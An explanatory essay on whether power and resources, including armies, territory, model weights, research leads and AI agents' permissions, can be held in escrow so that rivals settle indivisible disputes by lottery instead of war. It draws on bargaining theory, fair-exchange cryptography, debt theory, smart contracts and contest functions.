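# Whether control over power and resources can be deposited in escrow

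## What is an escrow, and why would rivals want one for a prize they cannot divide?

In an escrow, a third party holds something of value and releases it when an agreed condition is met. Most people encounter one when they buy a house. The buyer's money and the seller's deed both go to a neutral holder, who hands them over only once both have arrived, so neither side has to go first and trust the other to follow.

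Rivals can face a similar difficulty over much larger things. Two states may claim one throne or one holy place, and two armed factions may claim one government. If neither will accept a share, they can fight, or they can draw lots and let the winner take the whole. Drawing lots plainly does less damage, but the loser may then fight anyway. With money, escrow solves this problem because the escrow holder already has the prize when the lots are drawn. It is much less clear whether escrow can do the same for an army, a stock of computing power, a territory or some other form of power, and the answer depends on how the escrow works.

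California, where property sales depend heavily on escrow, defines it in section 17003 of its Financial Code. One person delivers a document, money, evidence of title or another "thing of value" to a third person, who keeps it until "the happening of a specified event or the performance of a prescribed condition" and then delivers it to whoever the terms name. The California Department of Real Estate's chapter *Escrow* adds that a valid sale escrow needs a binding agreement between the parties as well as the conditional delivery. According to the chapter, the holder follows the written instructions, has no discretion and does not mediate. Once both parties have signed joint instructions, neither can change them alone, and if they quarrel the holder can ask a court what to do. Because the holder must deliver money rather than a promise of it, nothing can be paid out until the cheques have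 cleared, which can take up to ten days.

Suppose two people, A and B, both claim the same 100 tokens, and each has half of them. They agree that a coin toss will decide who gets all 100. If they toss before handing over any tokens, the loser still has 50 and every reason to keep them. So each first becomes a depositor, sending 50 tokens to a holder with signed instructions to pay all 100 to A on heads or to B on tails. After the holder checks that all 100 have arrived, somebody tosses the coin in front of both depositors. It lands tails, and the holder pays B. A may be bitter, but A has no tokens left to withhold, and the payment does not need A's consent.

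Each side has an even chance before the toss and wants the deal, but the loser would rather back out afterward. Escrow has both sides give up their tokens before the toss, while they are still willing. Tokens also suit escrow because, although the holder may be tempted to run off with them, having them does not make the holder any harder to arrest.

### Fighting as a costly lottery

The argument for a draw comes from the bargaining theory of war, a branch of political science that treats war as a failed negotiation. Its central puzzle is why two sides fight when fighting destroys things they could have kept, so that some peaceful settlement ought to leave both better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this with $100. Two parties can divide the money as they please, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30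 to each (half of $100, less the $20), so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both.

That reasoning requires that the parties can finely divide the stake, meaning the thing in dispute. Suppose the stake is instead a throne, worth $100 to whoever sits on it and nothing to the other claimant. Only two settlements remain, and each leaves one claimant with nothing, which is worse than the $30 from fighting. Fearon accepted that an indivisible stake could in principle make war rational, and listed it as a third cause of war alongside private information and commitment problems. Private information is what each side knows about its own strength and has reason to hide or exaggerate. A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit all sides, but at least one will later gain by breaking it and nothing stops it.

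Fearon found indivisibility "less compelling" than the other two and left it out of the abstract, which refers to "essentially just two mechanisms." The doubt was empirical, since states can usually compensate each other in money or link one issue to another, and before the age of nationalism princes often bought and sold land. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots. Fearon noted that Mafia bosses apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Where states have not done such things, Fearon suspected that domestic politics was the main obstacle. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and alternating kings would have violated too many conventions to be workable domestically.

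Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), used the lottery that Fearon had mentioned in passing to remove indivisibility from the list. On Powell's account, a war over an indivisible stake is already a lottery, in which side A gets the whole stake with probability *p*, side B gets it with probability 1 − *p*, and the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of its value whoever wins. The two sides could instead agree to draw lots with the same odds and avoid the destruction. Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that the war would destroy a fifth of the stake's value. If the undamaged stake is worth 1, the two sides can expect the following.

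| | A expects | B expects | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | *p*(1 − *d*) = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.80 |
| A draw at the same odds | *p* = 0.60 | 1 − *p* = 0.40 | 1.00 |

The draw is worth 0.12 more to A than fighting and 0.08 more to B, and the two gains add up to the fifth that war would have destroyed. The parties do not have to settle on these exact odds. A prefers any draw that gives it more than a 0.48 chance, and B prefers any draw that gives it more than a 0.32 chance, so they can bargain over any chance for A between 0.48 and 0.68.

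Powell's result holds beyond the simple set-up. The expected outcome of any war, however complicated, can be described by each side's chance of winning and the share of the value lost if it wins. Both sides would do better with a lottery that gave them the same chances without the losses. This is true even for a government that likes to gamble, since the lottery offers it the same gamble without the destruction. In 1995 Fearon thought that a taste for risk might leave the two sides with no settlement they both preferred to war, but Powell credits him with later pointing out that the lottery argument covers that case too.

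The argument does require both sides to roughly agree about the odds. If fighting reduces the prize's expected value by a fifth, and A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 while B puts its own at 0.7, then A expects 0.64 from fighting and B expects 0.56. No draw can give them both that much, because their chances in a draw must add up to 1. A little overconfidence does no harm, since some draw is still acceptable to both sides as long as their two estimates add up to less than 1.25. Beyond that, the problem is private information, which escrow does not solve.

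Even after Powell's reply, Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, listed indivisibility third among five reasons why bargaining fails. They argued that parties who cannot divide a prize have no way to realise the division of resources they expect from a war. Powell's argument seems stronger, because a random draw weighted by the odds of war gives each side exactly its expected share without dividing the prize. The older view still holds, but only for stakes over which the parties cannot use a draw. A government that could not have persuaded its public to accept alternating kings might also have failed to persuade it to accept a coin toss for the crown, and believers who refuse to divide a shrine may also refuse to gamble for it.

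### After the draw

Even if a draw is better for both sides, they seldom settle for one. Powell argues that this is because they cannot commit themselves to the result.

With the same numbers, if B loses the draw, it can accept the result and get nothing, or fight and expect 0.32, provided the draw has not changed the balance of forces. B would therefore fight. A would also fight if it lost, because it would expect 0.48 from war and nothing from accepting the result. Both sides can foresee this, so at the outset the draw is worth no more to them than the war that will follow it, which is 0.48 for A and 0.32 for B. They lose 0.2 between them because they cannot commit to accepting the result, and 0.2 is the most they would jointly pay a holder who could enforce it.

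Powell compares the situation to a contract dispute. Going to court is expensive, so if an arbitrator would give each party roughly the same chance of winning as a court would, both gain by choosing arbitration, provided it is binding. If the loser can ignore the award or go to court anyway, the parties have paid for an extra hearing and still face a trial. A court can enforce the award between private litigants, but two states, or two factions in a civil war, may have no higher authority to enforce it.

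Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, extend the point to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. Their example is a holy site that two countries claim and cannot divide. The countries might allocate it at random, but once they know who has won, the loser "has no reason to concede rather than fight" unless it has already bound itself to honour the outcome. The paper's wider claim is that great intelligence does not remove this difficulty. Two very capable systems could both see that a random draw is better than a war and still be unable to rely on the loser to honour the result.

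Clifton and colleagues think that AGIs might find it easier than humans to make binding promises. One system could let another inspect copies of itself until the other was satisfied about what it had committed itself to do. Or the rivals could build a joint successor, a new agent whose goal is to act on the terms of their treaty. But they caution that AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can design such successors or read each other's workings, and that a system that stops to make itself more transparent may fall behind one that does not. Strong powers of commitment are also dangerous, because two parties can bind themselves to conflicting demands. Their full list of the causes of conflict includes indivisibility only when it is combined with an inability to randomise. That limited role is about right, given Powell's argument.

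Inspection and escrow both address the loser's temptation to break its word. Inspection is meant to show that the loser will want to keep it, whereas escrow, at least as it works with tokens, makes the loser's wishes irrelevant. This appeals to rivals who cannot read each other's intentions. Escrow has to worsen the loser's prospects in a fight, because the loser will comply only if fighting offers it no more than giving in.

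### Depositing the stake and depositing a bond

A party can deposit the stake itself with a holder, as the two claimants did with their tokens, or it can leave the stake where it is and deposit a bond, something else of value that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement. Depositing the stake prevents the loser from withholding it, while a bond only penalizes the loser for doing so. In the worked example, B expects 0.32 from fighting after a lost draw, so B's expected loss from forfeiting the bond would have to exceed 0.32 to keep B from fighting.

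Hostile governments have used deposits for both purposes in a single settlement. In January 1981 Iran held 52 Americans, the United States controlled large Iranian assets, and Algeria acted as intermediary. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), the principal text of the Algiers Accords, required the United States to move Iranian cash, gold and securities worth $7.955 billion to a central bank acceptable to both sides. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986), the assets went to the Bank of England, with the Algerian Central Bank as escrow agent. Once the deposit was reported complete, Iran had to release the captives. After Algeria certified that they had left, the Bank of England would pay $3.667 billion to clear certain bank loans to Iran, keep $1.418 billion in escrow against other debts and disputed sums, and send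 the rest to Iran.

Until Algeria certified the departure, either government could cancel on 72 hours' notice, and the assets would normally go back to the United States. But if the United States gave notice and Algeria certified the departure within those 72 hours, the payment still went ahead. The drafters thus prevented Washington from getting its people home during the notice period without paying.

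Here the disputed thing itself was deposited, though its release depended on the captives' departure, not on a draw. The Accords also set up a separate security account for American claims against Iran, which a new tribunal would decide. Half of each further transfer of Iranian deposits from banks in the United States went into the account until it reached $1 billion, and Iran had to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Iran would get back whatever was left after the tribunal's president certified that all awards against it had been met. The account worked much like a bond, since it secured an Iranian promise with Iranian money. But unlike with a pure bond, the holder paid awards directly from the account whether or not Iran had broken its word.

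Iran gave up the captives directly, and the escrow holder kept only the money, which a bank could hold in an account. Money suits escrow because moving it from New York to the Bank of England did not change it, and because holding it did not make the bank a military power.

The stake could instead be command of an army. If the soldiers start to take the holder's orders, the holder has an army, and A and B may have no way to make the holder give it up to the winner. If the soldiers keep taking A's orders, A has deposited nothing, whatever A has signed, and can still fight after losing the draw. Some territory raises a milder version of this problem. Powell names the Golan Heights in the 1967 war and Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis as stakes that also affected the parties' future bargaining power. In disputes of this kind, a large and sudden shift of power can itself cause war. Depositing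 such a stake changes who would win the next fight and may create a new contender. Escrow works for 100 tokens only if the holder can keep them without being able to use them, and it is far from obvious that anyone can keep power in that way.

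## What must be true of a thing before it can be held in escrow?

When A and B each sent 50 tokens to a holder, they had no reason to think about what makes a token easy to hold. The holder can count tokens, neither depositor still has them afterward, and the winner can spend them as well as the loser could have. An army or a body of secret research may have none of these properties. Before an escrow can settle who gets a stake, five things have to be true:

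1. The depositor can part with the stake. If it works only with the depositor's cooperation, a depositor who loses the draw can refuse to cooperate and leave the winner with very little.
2. The depositor keeps no copy. A loser with a copy has given nothing up, and the winner has only drawn level.
3. The holder can check that it has received the whole stake. Otherwise each side will be tempted to deposit a part and, if it loses, to fight with the rest.
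4. Having the stake gives the holder no decisive advantage over the depositors. A holder who becomes stronger than both of them can keep it.
5. The holder can deliver the stake to the winner in working order. A prize that spoils in the vault may be worth less than the winner could have expected from a war.

A stake need not meet these conditions perfectly. Suppose again that war would destroy a fifth of the stake's value. Both sides still gain from a draw at the odds of war if the stake loses a tenth of its value while the holder has it, but they would rather fight if it loses more than a fifth. A loser who has hidden a small part of its deposit may also be too weak to do anything with it.

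### Why two rivals need a holder at all

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem in online trade. When two strangers want to swap electronic items, such as a payment and a piece of software, whoever sends first risks getting nothing back. A fair exchange is a procedure that removes this risk by ensuring that, at the end, either each side has the other's item or neither has learned anything about it. *Fairness in Electronic Commerce* (Asokan, 1998) distinguishes strong fairness, which the procedure guarantees, from weak fairness, which only gives the cheated party evidence for a later dispute. Rivals need strong fairness when no court can settle their disputes.

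Two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange by themselves. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) calls this a "foundational truth" and cites Pagnia and Gärtner, who published the result in 1999. *Fair Exchange*, a later survey by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, credits Even and Yacobi with the following proof from 1980. Suppose A and B have a fair procedure that needs no outside help. It runs in rounds, each with one message from A to B and one back. In some round, say the tenth, A first has enough to use B's item. B distrusts A, so B will take part in that round only if an earlier round has already given B enough of A's item. But then B could stop after the ninth round with both items, so the procedure is not fair.

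Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange needs a participant whom everyone can trust in advance, even if messages arrive within a known time. Procedures that release the two items bit by bit avoid this requirement, but they make fairness only probable, and Asokan objects that they assume both sides have equal computing power.

A draw is even harder than a swap, because the loser has to give up its half for nothing, whereas the side that moves last in a swap already has the other's item.

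Pagnia and colleagues say the parties must know what procedure the third party is following, and that it must eventually answer every request. Knowing the procedure takes "detailed code inspection and the use of secured hardware." People usually leave that work to experts, so trusting the third party means trusting the experts. Asokan adds a safeguard for contract signing. If the third party tells one side that it has cancelled the exchange and gives the other a valid contract, the two signed statements together prove that it cheated, though the proof is useful only if someone can act on it.

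### Items that a holder can produce or cancel

Asokan also sorts items by what the third party can do if one side stops cooperating. An item is generatable if the third party can produce it without the sender's help. A contract is generatable if both sides agree beforehand to accept a replacement signed by the third party. An item is revocable if the third party can cancel it after delivery. A credit card payment is revocable because the card issuer can cancel it. When an item has either property, the third party can stay out of the exchange until something goes wrong and still guarantee strong fairness. An ordinary letter has neither property, because the third party cannot reproduce a letter it has never seen or take back what the recipient has learned from reading it.

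A party can make almost any digital item generatable by giving the third party a copy in advance. Pagnia and colleagues describe more efficient methods in which the sender encrypts the item and deposits only the key. But the encrypted file may turn out to be worthless, and then the third party can identify the cheat but cannot supply the item. Asokan's remedy is verifiable encryption, which includes a mathematical proof that the encrypted package contains what the sender promised. It works well for digital signatures because there is an exact test of whether a signature is valid.

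Making an item revocable is much harder. Pagnia and colleagues point out that once a provider has delivered a digital service, it cannot effectively take the service back, because the recipient can keep a private copy. Their examples of revocable items are payments, airline tickets and database access rights, all of which depend on someone else honouring them. An airline can turn away a passenger with a cancelled ticket, however many copies the passenger has printed. Pagnia and colleagues also insist that neither party should be able to revoke an item alone. A seller who could do so might wait until the exchange was over and then cancel what the buyer had received. A weapon or computer that the loser can still switch off remotely has the same defect.

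The usual definition of fair exchange requires that each side receive the other's item, but it lets the sender keep a copy. That is enough for commerce, where a shop can sell a program and keep the original without cheating anyone. But two rivals may be drawing lots for a program because each fears what the other could do with it. The escrow holder must then ensure that the loser keeps no copy, as well as give the program to the winner, and no fair exchange protocol does that with plain information.

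### Skills that a debtor cannot sign away

Economists studying loans found another limit on what people can hand over. Hart and Moore (1991), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, consider an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money but cannot promise to stay with the project. If the entrepreneur defaults, the investor can seize the project's machines but not the entrepreneur's skill and effort, which are the human capital of the title. Hart and Moore show that the threat of default or departure limits how much the entrepreneur can owe the investor at any date.

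In a simplified example, a project is worth $100 if the entrepreneur runs it and $60 if the investor seizes the assets and hires someone else. The entrepreneur has promised to repay $80. When the debt falls due, the entrepreneur offers $60 and threatens to quit, and the investor gains nothing by refusing. The promise of $80 was therefore worth only $60, and an investor who expects this will not lend against the remaining $40 of the project's value.

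A stricter contract would not recover the $40. The law does not let people sell themselves into servitude, and an unwilling expert can work badly in ways that nobody can prove. Suppose two claimants draw lots for a laboratory that only one of them knows how to run. If the other claimant wins, the holder can deliver the buildings, equipment and bank accounts, but the laboratory is worth only $60 without the expert's help. Winning a war might have left that claimant no better off, because the defeated expert could still refuse to work. But neither side should enter the draw believing that the full $100 is on offer.

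### Tokens, deeds and a car that obeys a contract

Tokens on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, come closest to meeting all five conditions. *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) explains that the blockchain can act as the trusted third party if both items in an exchange are entries on the ledger. It does so through smart contracts, programs that move the entries when agreed conditions hold. A depositor may keep copies of every file and password connected with the tokens, but the copies are useless once the ledger has assigned the tokens to someone else, because owning a token means having the entry. Early electronic cash worked on the same principle. Anyone could copy a coin, which was a string of digits with a bank's signature, but the bank would accept it only once.

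The condition that the holder gain no decisive advantage needs a small qualification even here. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the operators who order transactions can see what other people are about to do and insert their own transactions just before or after, at the users' expense. It also cites incidents in which someone exploited a lopsided payoff in such commitments and caused a $20 million loss. This makes the ledger more expensive to use, but it does not give the operators the means to conquer the depositors.

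Cryptographers have tried to extend the method to other digital goods. *New Quantum Internet Applications via Verifiable One-Time Programs* (2025) combines a blockchain with one-time programs, which a recipient can run only once, on a single input. In the proposed exchange, a program releases the item only when it receives proof that the blockchain includes a required record. If either party is dishonest, no exchange takes place. This would solve the problem of who goes first, as long as both sides trust the blockchain, but the sender could still keep the original.

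Legal title to land meets the conditions for a different reason. A seller who has signed a deed may still live in the house and have copies of the deed, but the buyer gets the house because a court will order the seller out and officers will carry out the order. Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who proposed smart contracts in the 1990s, observes in *Smart Liens* that governments usually do this enforcing for property rights in general, at taxpayers' expense. As long as they do, an escrow holder can deliver a house by releasing a deed. Two governments that both claim a province could also deposit signed deeds of transfer, but if nobody will remove the loser's troops, receiving the deed won't give the winner control of the province.

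Szabo wanted to build the enforcement into the property itself. *Smart Liens* proposes a cryptographic system that requires both the lender and the borrower to identify themselves before the property will work. Szabo's best-known example is a car bought on credit. In a passage quoted in Blockworks' *The sci-fi future of onchain assets and smart locks*, the lock "returns control of the car keys to the bank" if the buyer stops paying. In the full design, the bank can use its own means of access only after the buyer has missed payments for a certain time, and the last payment permanently disables it. Szabo also saw that the lock should have exceptions so that it doesn't stop a car on the freeway.

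A use lock is a device that leaves an object with its owner but stops it working without a third party's permission. This makes escrow much easier, because the stake can stay where it is while the third party holds only the permission. The lock's hardware does part of the third party's work. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* describes the tamper-resistant component in some devices as the third party "by proxy," since it carries out the third party's wishes inside a machine that the user carries.

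Crude versions of the self-repossessing car exist. Szabo wrote in *smart contracts expand credit* (2006) that real examples were becoming more common, though the process was "far more manual" than his 1994 idea. According to Blockworks, car lenders now fit starter interrupt devices that can remotely disable the car of a borrower who has fallen behind, but nobody has built exactly what Szabo described.

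Whether a locked car meets the conditions depends on how hard the lock is to break. Szabo made the same point about vending machines, which are safe as long as the cash inside is worth less than the trouble of breaking in. A borrower who tears out a starter interrupt device gains one car and still has to deal with the lender and the courts. A government that has lost a draw for its own survival would do almost anything to open the lock, could assign its best engineers to the job, and would not have to worry about the police. In *Proplets*, Szabo expected devices for controlling property to help even with weapons of mass destruction. That seems optimistic, because the owners of such weapons also have laboratories that could work on defeating the devices. The same worry applies to any attempt to lock computing chips.

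### What a smart contract can reach

AI agents are programs that plan and carry out tasks for a user. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) ask what systems these agents will need to make agreements with one another. They start from the same commitment problem as Fearon and Powell and list escrow payments among the devices that could help. They think existing smart contracts will be enough for payments. One agent can publish a contract that transfers money under stated conditions, and the other can read it and verify the terms, as two humans could.

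Chan and colleagues think the main limit on smart contracts is the range of transactions that a blockchain can carry out. An agreement about a building may depend on the building's appearance or physical condition, and they write that smart contracts are "inapplicable" without a reliable digital connection to such facts. Sun and colleagues raise the related problem that a contract can work perfectly and still produce the wrong result if its inputs are false, and that the parties may have good reason to falsify them.

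The difficulty affects one of the more ambitious uses Chan and colleagues suggest. Future agents that develop AI systems might promise not to exceed certain capability levels without adequate safeguards, as long as others do the same. A smart contract could take money from an agent that broke this promise if a trustworthy source reported the breach. It could not take away the agent's ability to build the system, because that ability is not an entry on any ledger.

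### Model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. They are stored in an ordinary computer file. The developer can send this file to a holder, who can later deliver it intact to the winner, though the winner needs the right software and chips to run it. The other three conditions are harder to meet.

A holder with enough chips could run the model for its own benefit. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir introduced in 1979, does much to prevent this. It splits a secret among several custodians so that a chosen number of them can recover it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

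Suppose the secret is 42, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The depositor picks a random number, say 30, computes 42 + 30*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3, and keeps only the remainders after division by 97. The custodians receive 72, 5 and 35. Any two of them can work out the line through their numbers and find its value at *x* = 0, which is 42. One custodian alone learns nothing about the secret. Given only 72, every secret from 0 to 96 is still possible, because each would give 72 with exactly one choice of random number. With model weights, the depositor would encrypt the file, give the encrypted version to the holder, and split the key in this way.

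No single custodian can then use the model, although any two who conspire can. But the depositor had the whole file before splitting the key, and the custodians cannot tell from their shares what the depositor did with the file afterward.

The holder must also check that the file is the right one. Pagnia and colleagues explain that this is easy for widely used software, because the holder can compute the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, and compare it with a public one. They warn that a promise such as "high performance" is too vague for a formal check. A secret model has no public fingerprint, so the holder would probably have to run it to test how well it performs. But a holder who can test the model can also use it. Pagnia and colleagues suggest that one trusted party could check the items while another exchanges them. An inspector could then test the model briefly under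 supervision and a different body could keep it, but someone outside the two rivals would still have had access. Even a thorough test would show only that the deposited model is good, so a laboratory could deposit last year's model and secretly keep a better one.

Copies are the most serious problem. In 2010 Perito and Tsudik proposed a way to prove secure erasure on small embedded devices, the simple computers inside other equipment. An inspector sends the device as much random data as its entire memory can hold, then asks for the data back. Random data does not compress, so a device that returns all of it must have overwritten what was there before. The inspector must know how much memory the device really has and make sure that no other machine helps it during the test.

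Such a proof can show that a particular device holds no copy, but it can't rule out a copy on a device the inspector has never seen. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. To prove that the depositor kept no copy, an inspector would have to account for every drive that could have been connected to the original at any time since training. Secret sharing and proofs of erasure can't do that, and better versions of them wouldn't help, because the missing evidence is about devices that nobody inspected.

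A more promising option for rivals who plan ahead is to train a new model together on sealed hardware that neither controls, so that no complete copy ever leaves it. Escrow would then depend on the seals, which inspectors can at least examine. This would not help with a model that has already been on one company's servers for months. For such a model, it may be enough to hold the chips in escrow, so that the loser lacks the computing power to run its copy.

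### Know-how

Some know-how exists in documents, which pose the same difficulties for a holder as weights do. But people also know things that they have never managed to write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied this tacit knowledge by interviewing nuclear weapons designers and comparing the histories of national weapons programs. The designers had computer simulations, but the simulations left things out, and it took years of practice alongside experienced colleagues to judge when an omission mattered. The Soviet Union had received a description of the American bomb's design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built it, but both countries still needed years of work to make their own.

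MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense become uninvented. Anyone who wanted them later would have to rediscover much of the skill and could not simply copy the old designs. They qualified this heavily, noting that the new designers would know that a bomb is possible and could buy computers and other equipment that the first designers lacked.

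This makes know-how partly exempt from the problem of copies. A loser who keeps every document but has disbanded its team has kept less than it seems, and its skills will fade further as the former members take other work and retire. But that fading takes many years, and a loser who wants to fight may do so within days. Tacit knowledge is also harder to deliver, for the same reason that it is harder to copy. A winner who receives only the documents will be in roughly the position of the Soviet designers with Fuchs's description. The holder could send the team itself, but its members can refuse to work, like the entrepreneur in Hart and Moore's theory. So MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence better supports an agreement that both sides will let a skill die out than an agreement to deliver it to the winner. The exemption would also shrink if an AI system learned to do the designers' work, because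 their skill would then be in a file that can be copied.

### A lead in research

Suppose that laboratory A is six months ahead of laboratory B, and the two agree to draw lots for the lead. A deposits all its results with an escrow holder, who gives them to B when A loses the draw. The laboratories are now level, because A's researchers remember what they did. For B to be six months ahead, A would have to stop work for six months while B continued. The holder cannot keep or deliver that pause, so B would have to rely on A's promise to stop, which is the kind of promise that escrow was supposed to make unnecessary.

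A lead also shrinks while it is in escrow. If A and B both pause for a two-month escrow and a third laboratory does not, a six-month lead over that laboratory becomes a four-month one. Pagnia and colleagues call an item time-sensitive if it loses value over time, like yesterday's share prices. Only the recipient knows when such an item arrived, so if the recipient complains that it came too late, the third party can't tell whether the recipient is honest or wants a second delivery. Asokan considers time-sensitive items difficult to exchange fairly over open networks by any technique, because an attacker can do the damage just by delaying messages for long enough. The loser of a draw would be in that attacker's position, since it could deprive the winner of the lead by disputing the handover until the lead was gone.

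### An agent's own ability to act

A person who deposits an office, a staff and a set of passwords can still plan, persuade and recruit. No human depositor can part with this most general form of human capital while alive and free. An AI agent differs in that somebody can stop the program, encrypt its weights, keep them for a year and restart it in the same state.

That makes it possible to deposit an AI agent's ability to act, but most of the earlier difficulties return. Another copy of the agent may be running elsewhere. A stopped agent cannot watch the holder, so it has to rely entirely on the holder's promise to restart it. The winner may receive a very capable system that still has the loser's aims and works as badly for the winner as a resentful expert would. It is also unclear whose ability is being deposited, since an agent can deposit only what its user cannot take back. Chan and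 colleagues consider a commitment device that modifies an agent's weights to make it carry out a promised action, but they point out that the user could shut the agent down.

Some of an agent's power is easier to hold in escrow. An agent acts through bank accounts, access rights and other people's software, and it can do little with these once the banks and software providers refuse its instructions. Both sides could transfer their agents' permissions to a holder before the draw. Copies of the old passwords would then be worthless, like copies of the cancelled airline ticket, as long as the banks and providers kept to the arrangement.

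## What can the loser still do after the draw?

A holder can keep only what the parties hand over, and rivals who distrust each other will not hand over everything. Once its deposit is gone, the loser of a draw still has its residual capacity, meaning whatever it can do by force, sabotage or rebuilding. This takes six main forms:

1. Forces not deposited. A government may deposit its missiles but keep its infantry, which it needs for policing and against other neighbours. In Angola in 1992 the rebel movement UNITA lost an election and went back to war with troops it had kept.
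2. Hidden reserves. The loser may have weapons, money or computers that it never declared, so the holder did not know to ask for them.
3. The ability to rebuild. Factories and skilled people can replace what the loser gave up. A laboratory that deposited its chips but kept a copy of its model needs only new chips.
4. Sabotage of the stake. It takes far less strength to set fire to an oil field than to capture it.
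5. Allies. A third party that deposited nothing can join the loser's side.
6. Attack before the handover is complete. For a time after the draw the winner does not yet have the deposits, and the loser may never get a better chance.

A loser with all six may still comply, because a fight would bring heavy losses and probably defeat. The rivals therefore need to know how much each must deposit to make complying the loser's better choice.

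### From strength to a chance of winning

Economists use a contest function for this, a formula that turns two sides' capacities into each side's chance of winning a fight. The most common version is named after Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which people spend resources competing for a privilege or a profit. If the two sides have capacities *x* and *y*, the first side wins with probability

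*x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*).

The exponent *m* sets how reliably the stronger side wins. A side twice as strong as its opponent wins two times in three if *m* is 1, and four times in five if *m* is 2. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe contests with a low exponent as noisy in *Contest Functions*. The odds become even as *m* approaches zero, and the stronger side becomes certain to win as *m* grows without limit.

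*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas 1996) derives the formula from a few general conditions. The main one is that the odds in a contest between two parties depend only on those two parties' efforts. Tullock's version follows if only the proportion between their efforts also matters, so that doubling both leaves the odds unchanged. If the odds instead stay the same when both sides add an equal amount of effort, the result is a different formula, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between their efforts.

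Jia and colleagues report that researchers can barely tell the main formulas apart with the data they have, so it is hard to say which one suits real wars. Morale, intelligence and logistics help decide battles, but nobody can add them up, so researchers use casualties or numbers of personnel instead. A contest function is therefore better for understanding what a deposit depends on than for calculating one for two actual armies.

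### How much each side must deposit

The following model is this reference's own illustration. A and B each have capacity 1, and they dispute a stake worth *V* to whoever gets it. Each deposits a share *s* of its capacity and somebody makes a fair draw. The holder then gives both deposits to the winner, who has 1 + *s* against the loser's 1 − *s*. If the loser fights, its chance of winning is

*p* = (1 − *s*)^*m* / [(1 − *s*)^*m* + (1 + *s*)^*m*].

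Fighting costs the loser *c* whether or not it wins. It gets nothing by complying and *pV* − *c* on average by fighting, so it complies when *pV* is no more than *c*. Rearranging this gives the smallest deposit that works:

*s* = (*k* − 1) / (*k* + 1), where *k* = ((*V* − *c*) / *c*)^(1/*m*).

The winner has to be at least *k* times as strong as the loser. Suppose *V* is 100 and *c* is 20. The loser complies only if its chance of winning is 0.2 or less, so the winner's chance must be at least four times the loser's. When *m* is 1, the winner must also be four times as strong, so *k* is 4 and each side must deposit 0.6 of its capacity. The winner ends up with 1.6 and the loser with 0.4. When *m* is 2, the winner needs to be only twice as strong, and each side can deposit one third of its capacity.

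| Cost of fighting (*c*), with *V* = 100 | Deposit if *m* = 0.5 | Deposit if *m* = 1 | Deposit if *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 50 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the draw would hold without either side depositing anything in escrow. A loser that has kept all its forces has an even chance of winning 100, which is worth 50, but its losses from fighting would be at least that large.

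On these numbers, escrow works best where fighting causes heavy losses and the stronger side reliably wins, and worst in something like a guerrilla war, where a weak side can hold out for years and *m* is presumably low. The value of the stake matters just as much. If *V* is 1,000 and *c* is still 20, the required deposit at *m* = 1 rises from 0.6 to 0.96, so a government drawing lots for its own survival would have to deposit nearly everything.

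Rivals of unequal strength must make different deposits. In Powell's example, A would win a war with probability 0.6. If A has a capacity of 1.5 and B has 1, then with *m* at 1 and the same stake and cost, A must deposit two thirds of its capacity and B only half. The stronger side gives up a larger share as well as a larger amount, so it may well object.

The model differs from Powell's, in which war destroys a fraction of the prize, so a side that fights and fails loses nothing it would otherwise have had. The loser would then fight if it had any chance of winning, and only a complete deposit would make it comply. A partial deposit can work only if the loser risks something of its own by fighting, such as its soldiers' lives or its leaders' freedom.

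### Reserves, allies and rebuilding

At *m* = 1 and *s* = 0.6, the loser's chance of winning is exactly 0.20. Suppose it has hidden a reserve of 0.2. It now has 0.6 against the winner's 1.6, and its chance rises to 0.6 / 2.2, or about 0.27. The loser expects to gain 27 from fighting and lose 20, so it fights.

The parties could allow for a hidden reserve by depositing more. To cover a reserve of 0.2, each would have to deposit 0.76 of its declared capacity. But this stops working when the reserve is larger than 0.5, because a loser with that much hidden would fight even after depositing everything it had declared.

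Both sides also have a reason to hide a small reserve, even if they fully intend to comply. Neither knows who will win the draw, and a reserve would give the loser some protection against an opponent four times as strong.

Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, survey bargaining between rivals who lack information about each other. If the balance of power is known and only the two sides' costs of fighting are secret, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to strength, and both will accept it. If strength itself is secret, there may be no bargaining procedure that guarantees peace, even when the parties can sign a binding treaty and neither gains by striking first. A strong side will accept only a large share, but a weak side would then claim to be strong to get the same share. To discourage such claims, the procedure has to attach some risk of war to them.

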